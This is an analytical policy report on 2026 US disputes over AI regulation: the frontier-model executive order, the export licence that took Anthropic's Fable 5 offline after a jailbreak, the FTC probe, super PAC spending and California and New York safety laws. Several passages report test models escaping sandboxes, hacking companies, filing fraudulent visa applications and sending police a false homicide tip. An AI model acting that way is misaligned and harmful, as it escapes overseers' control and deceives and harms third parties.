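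By early May the press was reporting a plan to vet frontier models before their release. Scaling Laws' podcast episode *An "FDA for AI" at the White House?* (2026) discussed the plan with Dean Ball, who had advised Trump's White House on AI, and covered the executive branch's lack of clear legal authority to carry it out. Later that month Trump abruptly postponed signing an executive order on the subject, after the White House had already invited AI executives, according to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026).

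Trump signed a nearly identical order on 2 June. The main difference was how long the government could examine a model before the developer gave it to other partners. The final order allowed 30 days. The May draft had allowed up to 90, and some people in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. The director of the National Security Agency would use classified tests of a model's hacking abilities to decide whether it was a "covered frontier model". Its developer could then let the government examine it and help choose the "trusted partners" who would get it early to strengthen critical infrastructure. The order also stated that nothing in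 this part of it authorised mandatory licensing of new models. Ten days later, Commerce required Anthropic to get a licence. Commerce relied on a different law, so it did not strictly break the order, but the requirement greatly weakened the order's assurance against mandatory licensing.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, describes it as a version of Mythos for general use, with the same abilities but more safeguards. Officials feared that users could "jailbreak" it, meaning trick it into ignoring those safeguards. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Sacks wrote on X that the White House had asked Amodei to fix or withdraw Fable and that Amodei had declined.

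At 5:21 p.m. that Friday, Anthropic received an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for a particular export. According to Schneider (2026) in *Emergency Pod*, a call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, apparently helped prompt the letter. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, so Jassy had no obvious reason to want the company to fail.

The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreigner, even one of its own employees in the United States, could use Fable 5 or the related but more powerful Mythos 5. The company could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

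Commerce gave two legal grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets it place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave the second ground some factual basis, but knew of no precedent for applying the regulation to every foreigner in every country.

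The order also treated using a model over the internet as an export. Commerce had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export as long as no code or technology was transferred. Congress was considering a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that some lawmakers thought the existing law did not cover it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority.

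Anthropic objected the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), saying that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a single, narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking Fable to read a particular piece of software and fix its flaws. The company said the technique had found a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. It doubted that any developer could make a model impossible to jailbreak, and warned that the government's standard would stop nearly all new releases if it applied to everyone.

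Two days earlier, Anthropic had asked Congress for stricter rules. It now repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". This is consistent, since a company can want the government to have a power and still object when officials improvise it. Anthropic's objection would be more convincing if the order had been against a competitor.

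Commerce began easing its controls on 26 June, when it let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 the same day, but only to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government had asked OpenAI to limit the release. Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after Fable went offline, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test its future frontier models before release.

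Some controls remained. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a CNBC report that Anthropic and OpenAI now needed the government's approval for the lists of partners who could use their cybersecurity models. The White House called this voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed. A developer that had just seen officials shut down a competitor's product might well hesitate to refuse.

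### Did officials single out Anthropic?

Just Security noted that nobody had explained why the order covered only Anthropic's models, and that some suspected a link to the Pentagon's designation of the company as a supply chain risk. Anthropic received a binding order, while OpenAI received a request. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic believed that the same jailbreak would work on OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.5, which stayed on sale.

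But Anthropic had already refused a request, and OpenAI accepted one. A jailbreak also matters more in a more powerful model, and Fable was briefly the most powerful model widely available to the public. Semafor also reports a worry that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. None of these reasons depends on what Anthropic had said about regulation.

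The breadth of the order is harder to justify. If Commerce feared Chinese and Russian intelligence services, it is hard to see why it had to stop a Canadian law firm or an Anthropic engineer with a British passport. The page for Schneider's podcast quotes a complaint that Canadians could not use the models while loopholes let the chips used to make them reach China. The Free Press Journal reports that, according to Anthropic, Commerce's own testers had found both the old and the new safeguards "extraordinarily strong". That would make the shutdown look excessive, though Anthropic is an interested party and strong safeguards can still have a dangerous flaw.

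On this evidence, the order was more likely a hasty security decision than a punishment for lobbying. Commerce lifted it within three weeks, and OpenAI, which had a much better relationship with the White House, also had to limit its next model. But Commerce acted without publishing a standard or holding a hearing, which is worrying because an official who wanted to hurt a critic could send the same kind of letter and give the same kind of reason.

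The episode also produced something closer to the critics' idea of regulatory capture than SB 53 was. Bove reports that Anthropic would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common way of scoring and responding to jailbreaks, which Anthropic hoped would become the basis of rules for the whole industry. Small developers might then have to meet a standard that four of the largest companies had written. The administration helped bring this about by pressing a company to cooperate, without the legislation that Sacks had warned against.

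### What the FTC is investigating

The *New York Post* first reported the FTC's investigation on 30 September, and an official confirmed it that day. Accounts differ on when the investigation began. Raw Story's *Trump admin quietly opens broad probe after handshake 'self-regulation' deal* (2026) says the agency opened it just days after Trump praised the industry's ability to police itself. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* says it opened in the summer, and *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) says it began before an unreleased OpenAI model went rogue.

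The FTC's investigation probably began in the summer of 2026 and became public at the end of September. If the rogue model was the one behind the attack on Hugging Face, the FTC must have started by July, too early to be responding to Amodei's essay. If the model was involved in a later incident, the FTC could have started as late as September, when the quarrel over the essay was under way.

The legal basis is ordinary, since the FTC Act forbids unfair or deceptive business practices. A company deceives consumers if it misleads them about something likely to affect their decisions, such as how carefully it tests its models. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. It is less familiar for a case to involve an AI agent that attacks a company during its developer's tests, because the victim may never have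 been the developer's customer.

On Wednesday 14 October the FTC sent civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena, to Anthropic and OpenAI. Each ran to more than 50 pages, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). The FTC asked for documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. It planned to send demands to other AI organisations later, and to make senior executives testify. A company can challenge such a demand, and the FTC has to go to court if the company refuses to comply.

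The FTC's October subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI are the latest reported step. Subpoenas help the agency gather evidence for a possible lawsuit, and receiving one does not mean that a company has broken the law. The spokesperson who confirmed the subpoenas declined to say more, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

Capelouto and Gold also name METR, the nonprofit evaluator, among the targets. METR would be an unusual defendant because the FTC Act generally applies to for-profit businesses. But the FTC can demand evidence from anyone who holds it, including nonprofits, and METR has tested both companies' models, so investigators may want it mainly as a witness.

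### The incidents and Anthropic's late disclosure

Anthropic and OpenAI have both reported that AI agents escaped from their testing environments and carried out cyberattacks. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a consumer-protection agency would have been expected to ask questions. The FTC had also investigated OpenAI before anyone at the White House accused the company of anything. In July 2023, under Lina Khan, it sent OpenAI a 20-page demand for information about data security and false statements that ChatGPT made about people. On the day of the October subpoenas, state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that it misled users about the safety of its chatbot.

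Officials also complained, more specifically, that Anthropic had been slow to report its own incidents. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that on 8 October the company told the State Department that one of its test models had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. The department had processed none of them, and nobody had hacked its systems. Philadelphia police said that an Anthropic model had also sent them a false tip about a homicide.

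The Super Intelligence Force, a new White House task force on AI, said Anthropic had discovered the incidents in late September. It called the use of government systems "fraudulent" and warned all AI companies that it would not tolerate "delayed notification". It said reporting and correcting such incidents was "not optional", but did not say what would happen to a company that did not comply.

Anthropic replied to the task force that the activity had stopped, and late on Friday 9 October it published a report confirming several incidents, including the one in Philadelphia. Curi and colleagues report no explanation from the company for waiting until October. Anthropic may have needed time to find out what its models had done. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* mentions an Axios report that developers and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of incidents.

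The officials' complaint is reasonable, especially about the homicide tip. Police can waste a lot of time on a false lead, and Anthropic, which had asked for laws on incident reporting, should have seen the need to tell them quickly. But no federal rule set a deadline, and state deadlines differ. A gap from late September to 8 October would probably fit within California's 15-day limit for serious incidents, but not the 72-hour limit in New York's law, which had not taken effect. Neither law clearly covers a visa application that nobody processed.

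### Reasons to suspect pressure

Two weeks before his agency confirmed the investigation, Ferguson said the companies' requests set off his "alarm bells," so a company might fairly doubt that he would treat it neutrally. But his remarks concerned competition, and the investigation concerns harm to consumers. If the investigation was already under way by August, his remarks also are not evidence of why it began, though he could still have influenced what the agency demanded and when it made the investigation public.

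Ferguson is also close to the White House. Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners in March 2025, and Ferguson helps to lead the Super Intelligence Force, as does Emil Michael, who wrote the Pentagon's memorandum against Anthropic. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that Michael will build the system developers will use to report breaches and jailbreaks to the government. There may be good reasons to give a defence official this job, but Anthropic is likely to worry that the Pentagon will use its safety reports against it in their dispute.

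The timing of the announcement is weaker evidence. *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) points out that the news came one day after the White House accord. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. The FTC usually keeps its investigations confidential, but it has confirmed others of great public interest, including those into Equifax in 2017 and Facebook in 2018. The White House may also have wanted to look tough on AI companies after praising self-policing, which would be a political motive but not one aimed at anyone's speech.

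The inclusion of METR is harder to explain as ordinary oversight. Sacks had questioned its independence on 13 September, and within weeks it was part of a federal investigation. A small nonprofit may struggle to answer a demand like the ones that Anthropic and OpenAI received, and other researchers may decide that evaluating models is not worth the trouble. Still, METR's independence is a legitimate subject for the FTC. A developer that tells customers an independent organisation has checked its model may be deceiving them if the organisation is not independent.

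The FTC under Ferguson has already been accused of using this kind of demand as punishment. In 2025 it demanded documents from Media Matters, a liberal nonprofit that criticises conservative media. That August a federal judge provisionally blocked the demand, finding that the group could probably prove retaliation, and the FTC appealed. The ruling makes it reasonable to be suspicious of a demand on METR, but the AI investigation has a much clearer public event behind it.

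### Evidence that would separate the two explanations

Google is a useful comparison because LawAI reports that its Gemini model hacked three companies during testing in May. CBS News describes the investigation as covering other AI companies too, but Anthropic and OpenAI are the only developers reported to have received demands in October. If Google never gets one, the FTC should have to explain why. Google's omission would not prove that the agency was punishing companies for wanting rules, though, because Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had also supported Amodei's call to slow down. Meta did not support the call, so it would be a better comparison if its models had similar incidents. For the export controls, the relevant comparison is how Commerce responds when someone jailbreaks an equally powerful model from a company that opposes regulation.

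Internal records would be better evidence than comparisons. The FTC's file should show when it opened the investigation and the reasons its staff gave. A July memorandum about Hugging Face would support the officials' account. September messages linking the subpoenas to Amodei's essay would support the companies' suspicions, much as Michael's memorandum did in the Pentagon case. These records may never become public unless a company goes to court.

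The full text of the demands would also help distinguish oversight from political pressure. An investigator would need information on the subjects Curi lists to find out whether a company had misled consumers about safety. Requests for Anthropic's correspondence with legislators or for drafts of Amodei's essay would be much harder to connect to that question. Some requests could serve either purpose. The FTC might ask who funds METR in order to check whether METR is independent, or to find out who is financing the administration's critics.

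## How has campaign money been used in this dispute?

While federal officials were investigating AI companies, people who ran or financed those companies spent heavily to elect the legislators who would regulate them. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. The two main networks were Leading the Future, which wants light regulation, and Public First, which wants stronger safeguards.

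### Leading the Future and Meta

Leading the Future started in August 2025 with about $100 million. Fortune (2025) reported that it would support friendly candidates in both parties, oppose those it thought were holding the industry back, and follow Sacks's approach to regulation. It wants a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. According to Sataua, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave another $25 million with his wife, Anna. By April 2026, the network said it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

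Leading the Future, an AI super PAC network, took its plan from the cryptocurrency industry. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) describes how a super PAC called Fairshake spent tens of millions of dollars in 2024 punishing candidates who favoured rules it disliked and rewarding possible allies in both parties. Leading the Future likewise has one arm for Democrats, Think Big, and one for Republicans, American Mission. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's findings, the network also routed more than $30 million through new Delaware companies. A watchdog alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules.

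In 2023, Andreessen warned about executives who support regulation because they would profit from it. Investors can also profit from preventing regulation, so his firm's donations raise the same suspicion. The donations establish a motive for what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, in which an industry weakens regulation for its own benefit.

Meta has its own political committees, including the American Technology Excellence Project and a committee for California. Fox News reported that Meta's super PAC would probably spend about $65 million, mainly on state races, which are not counted in the $79 million total for Congress. Focusing on the states makes sense for a company that objected to SB 1047. States could keep passing AI laws after the Senate rejected the moratorium, and a few hundred thousand dollars goes much further in a state legislative race than in a US Senate race.

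### Public First and Anthropic's $40 million

Two former members of Congress, Republican Chris Stewart and Democrat Brad Carson, founded Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) nonprofit. This type of nonprofit can keep its donors secret and may spend money on elections as long as this is not its main activity. Three super PACs work alongside Public First Action: Public First, Jobs and Democracy (for Democrats), and Defending Our Values (for Republicans). By the end of June 2026, the nonprofit had raised more than $80 million, a quarter of it in the previous ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

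Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action on 12 February (Anthropic, 2026) and another $20 million on 21 July (Anthropic, 2026). The press treated the first donation as campaign money. Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group backing AI regulation* (2026) said the money would back candidates, and mentioned Marsha Blackburn, a Republican who had opposed the moratorium and was running for governor of Tennessee.

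Anthropic had forbidden Public First Action to spend the company's donation on federal elections. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* reports that the company disclosed this only when a journalist asked whether the gift complied with the law that bars federal contractors from making political contributions. Until then, neither the company nor the group had corrected reports to the contrary. Transformer suggests that this helped the group, because candidates and other donors thought a very rich company was behind it. Because Anthropic campaigns for transparency, it should have corrected the reports. In July, Anthropic said that neither of its donations could be used to influence any federal, state or local election.

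The restriction limits Anthropic's role less than it seems to. Tax advisers usually read the rules as requiring a 501(c)(4) to spend less than half its money on election work. If Public First Action spends Anthropic's $40 million on public education, it can spend nearly $40 million of other people's money on elections. Without Anthropic's money, those other donors would also have to pay for the education.

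In April, Anthropic formed AnthroPAC, an ordinary political action committee that gives directly to candidates of both parties. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026) explains that employees fund it voluntarily and can give at most $5,000 a year each. In May, Anthropic's CEO, Amodei, gave $1 million of his own money to the Public First super PAC, as Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026) reports.

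### The campaign against Alex Bores

In November 2025, Leading the Future chose its first target, Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly who had co-written the RAISE Act. Bores was running in the Democratic primary for an open House seat in Manhattan. Weigel (2025) wrote in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* that Bores was far from the front of a crowded field at the time, and that being the first target of a $100 million fund boosted his campaign.

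The network's early television ads barely mentioned AI safety. They attacked Bores over his former job at Palantir, a data company, and over Palantir's work for immigration enforcement, which many Manhattan Democrats detest. Joe Lonsdale, one of Leading the Future's backers, had co-founded Palantir. The network also avoided the subject of AI in Texas. The Texas Tribune (2026) describes an ad that introduced Chris Gober, a Republican candidate for Congress, as a "MAGA warrior". The ad's closest reference to AI was a line about investing in technology to "defeat China".

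Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026) reports that by mid-February Leading the Future had spent $1.1 million against Bores, and Public First's Democratic arm was putting in $450,000 to support him. By the vote on 23 June, Leading the Future had spent more than $8.1 million. Sataua puts Public First's spending at about $15 million, while an article republished by Encode AI, an advocacy group that supports regulation, puts it at about $12 million. Including other groups, spending in support of Bores came to about $19 million, according to Rogelberg's *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (2026).

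Bores finished second to another Assembly member, Micah Lasher, who won with 39 percent of the vote. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and wanted a moratorium on new data centres. In his victory speech he told the two big AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you".

The evidence suggests that the $8 million spent against Bores did not defeat him. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Axios (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026) that Bores was polling in single digits before the attacks and finished within a few thousand votes of winning. Calvin wanted Bores to win, but Weigel had described the same weak start seven months earlier. Lasher was also the favourite and had $10 million in support from former mayor Michael Bloomberg. The attacks may even have helped Bores by making him famous, but the $19 million spent in his favour may also have helped, and one race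 is not enough to separate the two effects.

Leading the Future may have cared less about this seat than about legislators elsewhere. Molly White, who tracks the industry's election spending, told Michigan Public (*An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, 2026) that one junior member of Congress would have little effect on AI law, and that the super PACs mostly wanted to send a message to other candidates. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a trade group for technology companies, thought both sides were sending messages, with Leading the Future warning politicians not to regulate without the industry and Public First promising to protect those who did.

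If the attacks were a warning, some politicians ignored it. In Utah the Republican Doug Fiefia won a state Senate race in June after openly criticising the super PACs' money. But election results don't show whether other legislators decided not to write bills, so nobody can say how well any warning worked. The network seems to have had doubts. It did not celebrate Bores's defeat, and a person familiar with its strategy said it was unlikely to attack anyone else on that scale.

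### The November results

By early July, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had backed in primaries had won, according to a CNBC analysis reproduced in *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). A group can easily build such a record by backing candidates who are going to win anyway. In Illinois, where several primaries were close, AI and cryptocurrency groups spent nearly $20 million and mostly lost, according to *AI and Crypto spent nearly $20 million to reshape Illinois’s Democratic primaries* (Brown, 2026).

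Spending slowed after the Bores race. Sledge found that the two networks had put $50.7 million into primaries, and that only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. According to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million unspent. The table lists the main contested races the two networks entered, with figures from Sataua and from *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026).

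| Race | Leading the Future's side | Public First's side | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R), including money from a data-centre super PAC | None listed | Annie Andrews (D) |
| Nebraska, Senate | None listed | $274,485 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Ricketts |
| Florida, 25th District | $259,574 for Jared Moskowitz (D) | $857,426 for Scott Singer (R) | Moskowitz |
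| Montana, 1st District | $590,428 for Aaron Flint (R) | None listed | Sam Forstag (D), after Flint conceded |
| North Carolina, 1st District | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R), in the primary | None listed | Don Davis (D) |
| Alabama, 2nd District | None listed | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R), in the primary | Shomari Figures (D) |
| Colorado, 8th District | None listed | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Manny Rutinel (D) |

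Leading the Future won one of its four races, and Public First won two of its four. The candidates' parties explain these results better than Public First's claim that they were "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". The two networks supported six Republicans in these races, and five of them lost in a very good year for Democrats. In Florida, the only race in the table where the networks opposed each other, the Democrat backed by Leading the Future beat the Republican backed by Public First despite receiving less than a third as much money from the networks.

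South Carolina's was the only race where the money itself probably hurt the candidate it supported. Andrews called her opponent "Data Center Darline", and on election day voters across the country rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### What voters told pollsters

Polls help explain why the networks' ads so often avoided AI. In March, 57 percent of voters told NBC News that the risks of AI outweighed its benefits, Rogelberg reports. By September, more than 75 percent of people in a CNN poll had fears or concerns about AI's growth, according to *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026). But when Blue Rose Research asked more than 6,000 people about 39 issues, AI ranked only 29th in importance, although it had risen faster than any other issue. A candidate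 could therefore gain little by defending AI, and most voters were basing their decisions on other issues.

Public support for regulation depends heavily on what pollsters ask. Anthropic's February announcement cited a poll in which 69 percent of Americans said that the government was "not doing enough to regulate the use of AI". Respondents could give that answer because they worry about deepfakes or lost jobs, and have no opinion about testing frontier models. Political Bytes (2026) reports a Politico poll in which two-thirds of Americans supported either strict regulations or "broad principles" for the industry. These are very different policies, so both networks could claim the combined majority. Leading the Future, for example, says it wants a national framework with "strong and smart guardrails".

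### The capture charge on the campaign trail

In Kansas, a conservative group called Alliance for a Better Future paid for an ad that promoted AI and warned that politicians such as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Bernie Sanders would try to regulate it "for their benefit". The ad resembled the charge of regulatory capture, but it accused left-wing politicians, rather than AI companies, of seeking to gain from regulation. The group spent only $81,000, and its candidate lost.

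Candidates more often accused the industry of buying its way out of regulation. Fiefia complained of "tech oligarch" money, and Andrews made a similar point with a nickname for Graham. Lasher went further by refusing to distinguish between Anthropic, which wants rules, and the backers of Leading the Future, who want fewer.

### How the White House treated each network

Leading the Future angered the White House even though they agreed on most AI policy. The network had started without consulting Trump's staff and supported Democrats as well as Republicans, and one of its leaders had been press secretary to Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate. In October 2025 a White House official threatened its donors over political spending, not safety rules, telling NBC News that they "should think twice about getting on the wrong side of Trump world".

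Sacks instead welcomed a rival group, Innovation Council Action, which Trump's former deputy chief of staff Taylor Budowich announced in March 2026 with a promised $100 million. It ranked lawmakers by how closely they followed Trump's AI agenda. Almost three months later, Transformer's *What’s happened to MAGA’s $100m AI push?* found no record of election spending by the group, whose promotional YouTube video had 15 views.

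The White House had more reason to dislike Public First, which opposed preemption unless Congress passed something stronger. Anthropic announced its first donation on 12 February, and Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude 15 days later. The contract dispute was already months old, and neither court linked the order to the donation, though the timing looks suspicious. The threat to Leading the Future's donors is better evidence of how the administration behaved, because it shows that officials would threaten businesspeople who shared their views on AI if those people also helped Democrats. Anthropic's hiring of Biden officials and Amodei's support for Harris may therefore have hurt the company as much as its views on regulation did.

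### Was Anthropic defending legislators or buying influence?

The order of events favours the first explanation, because Leading the Future had announced its $100 million and begun attacking Bores before Anthropic gave anything. The February announcement said that "vast resources" had gone to groups opposing safeguards and that few groups were organised to support safeguards. A legislator who expects an $8 million attack for writing a safety law may well drop the bill unless somebody promises help.

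Kovacevich told Rogelberg that Leading the Future would probably not exist if Anthropic had not promoted state AI laws. This is plausible, though supporting a bill is a much milder act than spending millions to end its author's career. The safety side was also less outmatched than it said. By late June, groups favouring regulation had spent nearly $28 million on elections and their opponents $22 million, largely because of the Bores race.

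Anthropic denied that the policies it was paying to promote were for its own benefit, saying they meant "more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less". By Salop and Scheffman's reasoning, that does not fully answer the charge. The policies also included chip-export controls, which suit Anthropic commercially.

The federal bill that Anthropic was showing lawmakers by October complicates both explanations. It would have overridden much of the RAISE Act, only months after Anthropic's allies had spent at least $12 million trying to elect Bores, who co-wrote that law, to Congress. If the purpose was to defend state legislators, the company was soon willing to give up what they had passed. Bores was also an odd choice if the purpose was to buy votes for Anthropic's own bill, because the company had criticised his state law as unclear.

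No reported evidence shows that a candidate promised Anthropic anything, and Congress has not passed a law that the company's money could have shaped. The charge that Anthropic bought influence is therefore unproven, as is the same charge against Leading the Future's donors, who gave more money and could spend it directly on elections. The Congress that meets in January 2027 will be a better test. If members backed by Public First vote for stricter evaluation than Anthropic's draft proposed, the network will have strengthened supporters of regulation whom the company does not control. If they repeatedly side with Anthropic against the safety groups, the company's critics will have a much stronger case.

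## Do US states and other countries respond differently?

State officials mostly welcomed companies' support for safety laws. To win votes, they quoted the companies' warnings and promises, and they seldom asked in public whether the companies stood to gain. But they also weakened the laws at the industry's request, so companies could influence the laws without being publicly accused of it.

### California's experts

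In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, even though Anthropic had told him a month earlier that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Fortune (2024) had reported fears that regulation would benefit a few developers, including Anthropic, at the expense of competition. Newsom gave other reasons in his veto message, quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). He argued that a law covering only the largest models could give people a false sense of security, because smaller models might be just as dangerous, and that California needed rules based on evidence.

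Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley to lead a group that would gather this evidence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) presents the group's conclusions. It names more than 20 outside reviewers of the March 2025 draft and lists none as working for an AI developer. The group then received over a hundred public comments, some from developers, according to Farella Braun + Martel's *California’s New Roadmap for Frontier AI Policy*. The final version endorses no bill. It recommends a "trust but verify" approach, in which developers publish what they know about their models' risks and outsiders can check it. One precedent it cites is the tobacco industry, which concealed what it knew about smoking and lung cancer.

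Legislators could therefore cite a source that no company had written. But the group had ties to the industry. Li had co-founded World Labs, an AI start-up that Andreessen Horowitz helped finance, and had publicly opposed SB 1047. Andreessen Horowitz wanted fewer rules, so any influence this connection had on the report probably did not favour Anthropic.

Senator Scott Wiener based SB 53 on the report. Three advocacy organisations formally sponsored the bill, as California allows outside groups to do. Its more than 50 supporters included Anthropic, trade unions, parents' groups and the University of California. Wiener also drew on AI companies' past promises. A press release from the California State Senate said the bill would turn the voluntary commitments of Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic into law, creating a "level playing field", a phrase Anthropic also used in its letter of support.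 This is a shrewd way to pass a bill because companies can't easily call their own promises unworkable, but it also lets them set the standard.

The committee's analysis lists thirteen ways in which legislators later narrowed SB 53 to satisfy its opponents. For example, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed protection for contractors who report dangers, and let developers withhold from the public their risk assessments of models used internally. The analysis does not match each change to a lobbyist, but the opponents included the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, while Anthropic supported the bill. This is the best official evidence of industry influence on the California law, and that influence weakened it.

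One of the changes raised the revenue threshold for the full duties from $100 million to $500 million, which helped Anthropic's smaller rivals. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, all critics of the bill, objected to any such threshold. They argued that the law should cover every developer of a dangerous model, which would have burdened small developers. They cited the Chinese company DeepSeek and the expert report's warning against thresholds based on a developer's size. Legislators kept the threshold.

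Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had not endorsed SB 53 when Newsom signed it. The California Governor's Office's announcement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), quoted Wiener and the three leaders of the expert group but no company. KQED was less flattering about the bill's origins, headlining its report *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*.

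### The audit laws of September 2026

A year later, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed two California bills on outside audits, which Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. SB 813 sets criteria for the state to designate independent organisations that verify AI systems. AB 1405 requires the state to set up a register of AI auditors by 2029 and bars anyone not on it from auditing a company's compliance with state law. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that a software trade association opposed both bills because they would create a separate Californian system while national and international standards were still developing. Gizmodo's *Newsom Signs AI Industry-Approved AI Regulation Bills Into Law in California* instead presents the industry's approval as grounds for suspicion, noting that OpenAI announced its support only hours before the signing.

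A register of auditors restricts entry, much like the occupational licences Stigler studied. It could make audits scarcer and more expensive, which would hurt small developers most. It may also stop developers from hiring the most lenient auditor. Anthropic's endorsement is hard to reconcile with its own draft federal bill, which leaked a month later and would have overridden such state laws.

Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, said that California was taking the lead because Washington was "unable or unwilling to do so", according to the California State Senate's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. Later that month Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety plans, reviving parts of a bill he had vetoed in 2024. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) attributes the order to alarm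 over incidents of AI systems going rogue.

### New York copies California

Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, was open about working with AI companies. In spring 2025, he said on "The RAISE Act", an episode of the podcast *The Cognitive Revolution*, that he had accepted "probably 90%" of the industry's feedback and that AI labs were "not the enemy". To guard against one-sided advice, he also invited researchers and ordinary New Yorkers to suggest changes, warning that people with an economic interest in no regulation would certainly turn up.

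Bores and his co-sponsor, Senator Andrew Gounardes, also used OpenAI's warnings to argue for the RAISE Act, which they could do whether or not Altman supported the bill. That July, after Altman said that AI's ability to help create biological threats was becoming "quite significant", Gounardes (2025) cited the remark in *Sen. Gounardes & AM Bores* as a reason to pass the bill.

In New York, a governor can negotiate changes with a bill's sponsors after the legislature has passed it. City & State (2025) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul opened these talks with a text almost identical to SB 53, which California had changed significantly at AI developers' request. Lobbyists had argued that companies needed uniform state laws, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025), but the sponsors won back stricter incident-reporting rules. Tech:NYC (2025), an industry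 group, welcomed the alignment with California's law. OpenAI's Chris Lehane, quoted by GRIP, preferred a federal standard but called the combination of the two states' laws "a big step in the right direction".

The sponsors described the outcome as a victory over the industry. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025) said the bill had passed despite millions of dollars in lobbying by technology companies, and Bores said that he and his allies had defeated "AI oligarchs" who wanted to wipe out the bill. Both statements leave out how much the lobbyists gained. Hochul started from California's text, so the changes that companies had won there softened New York's law too.

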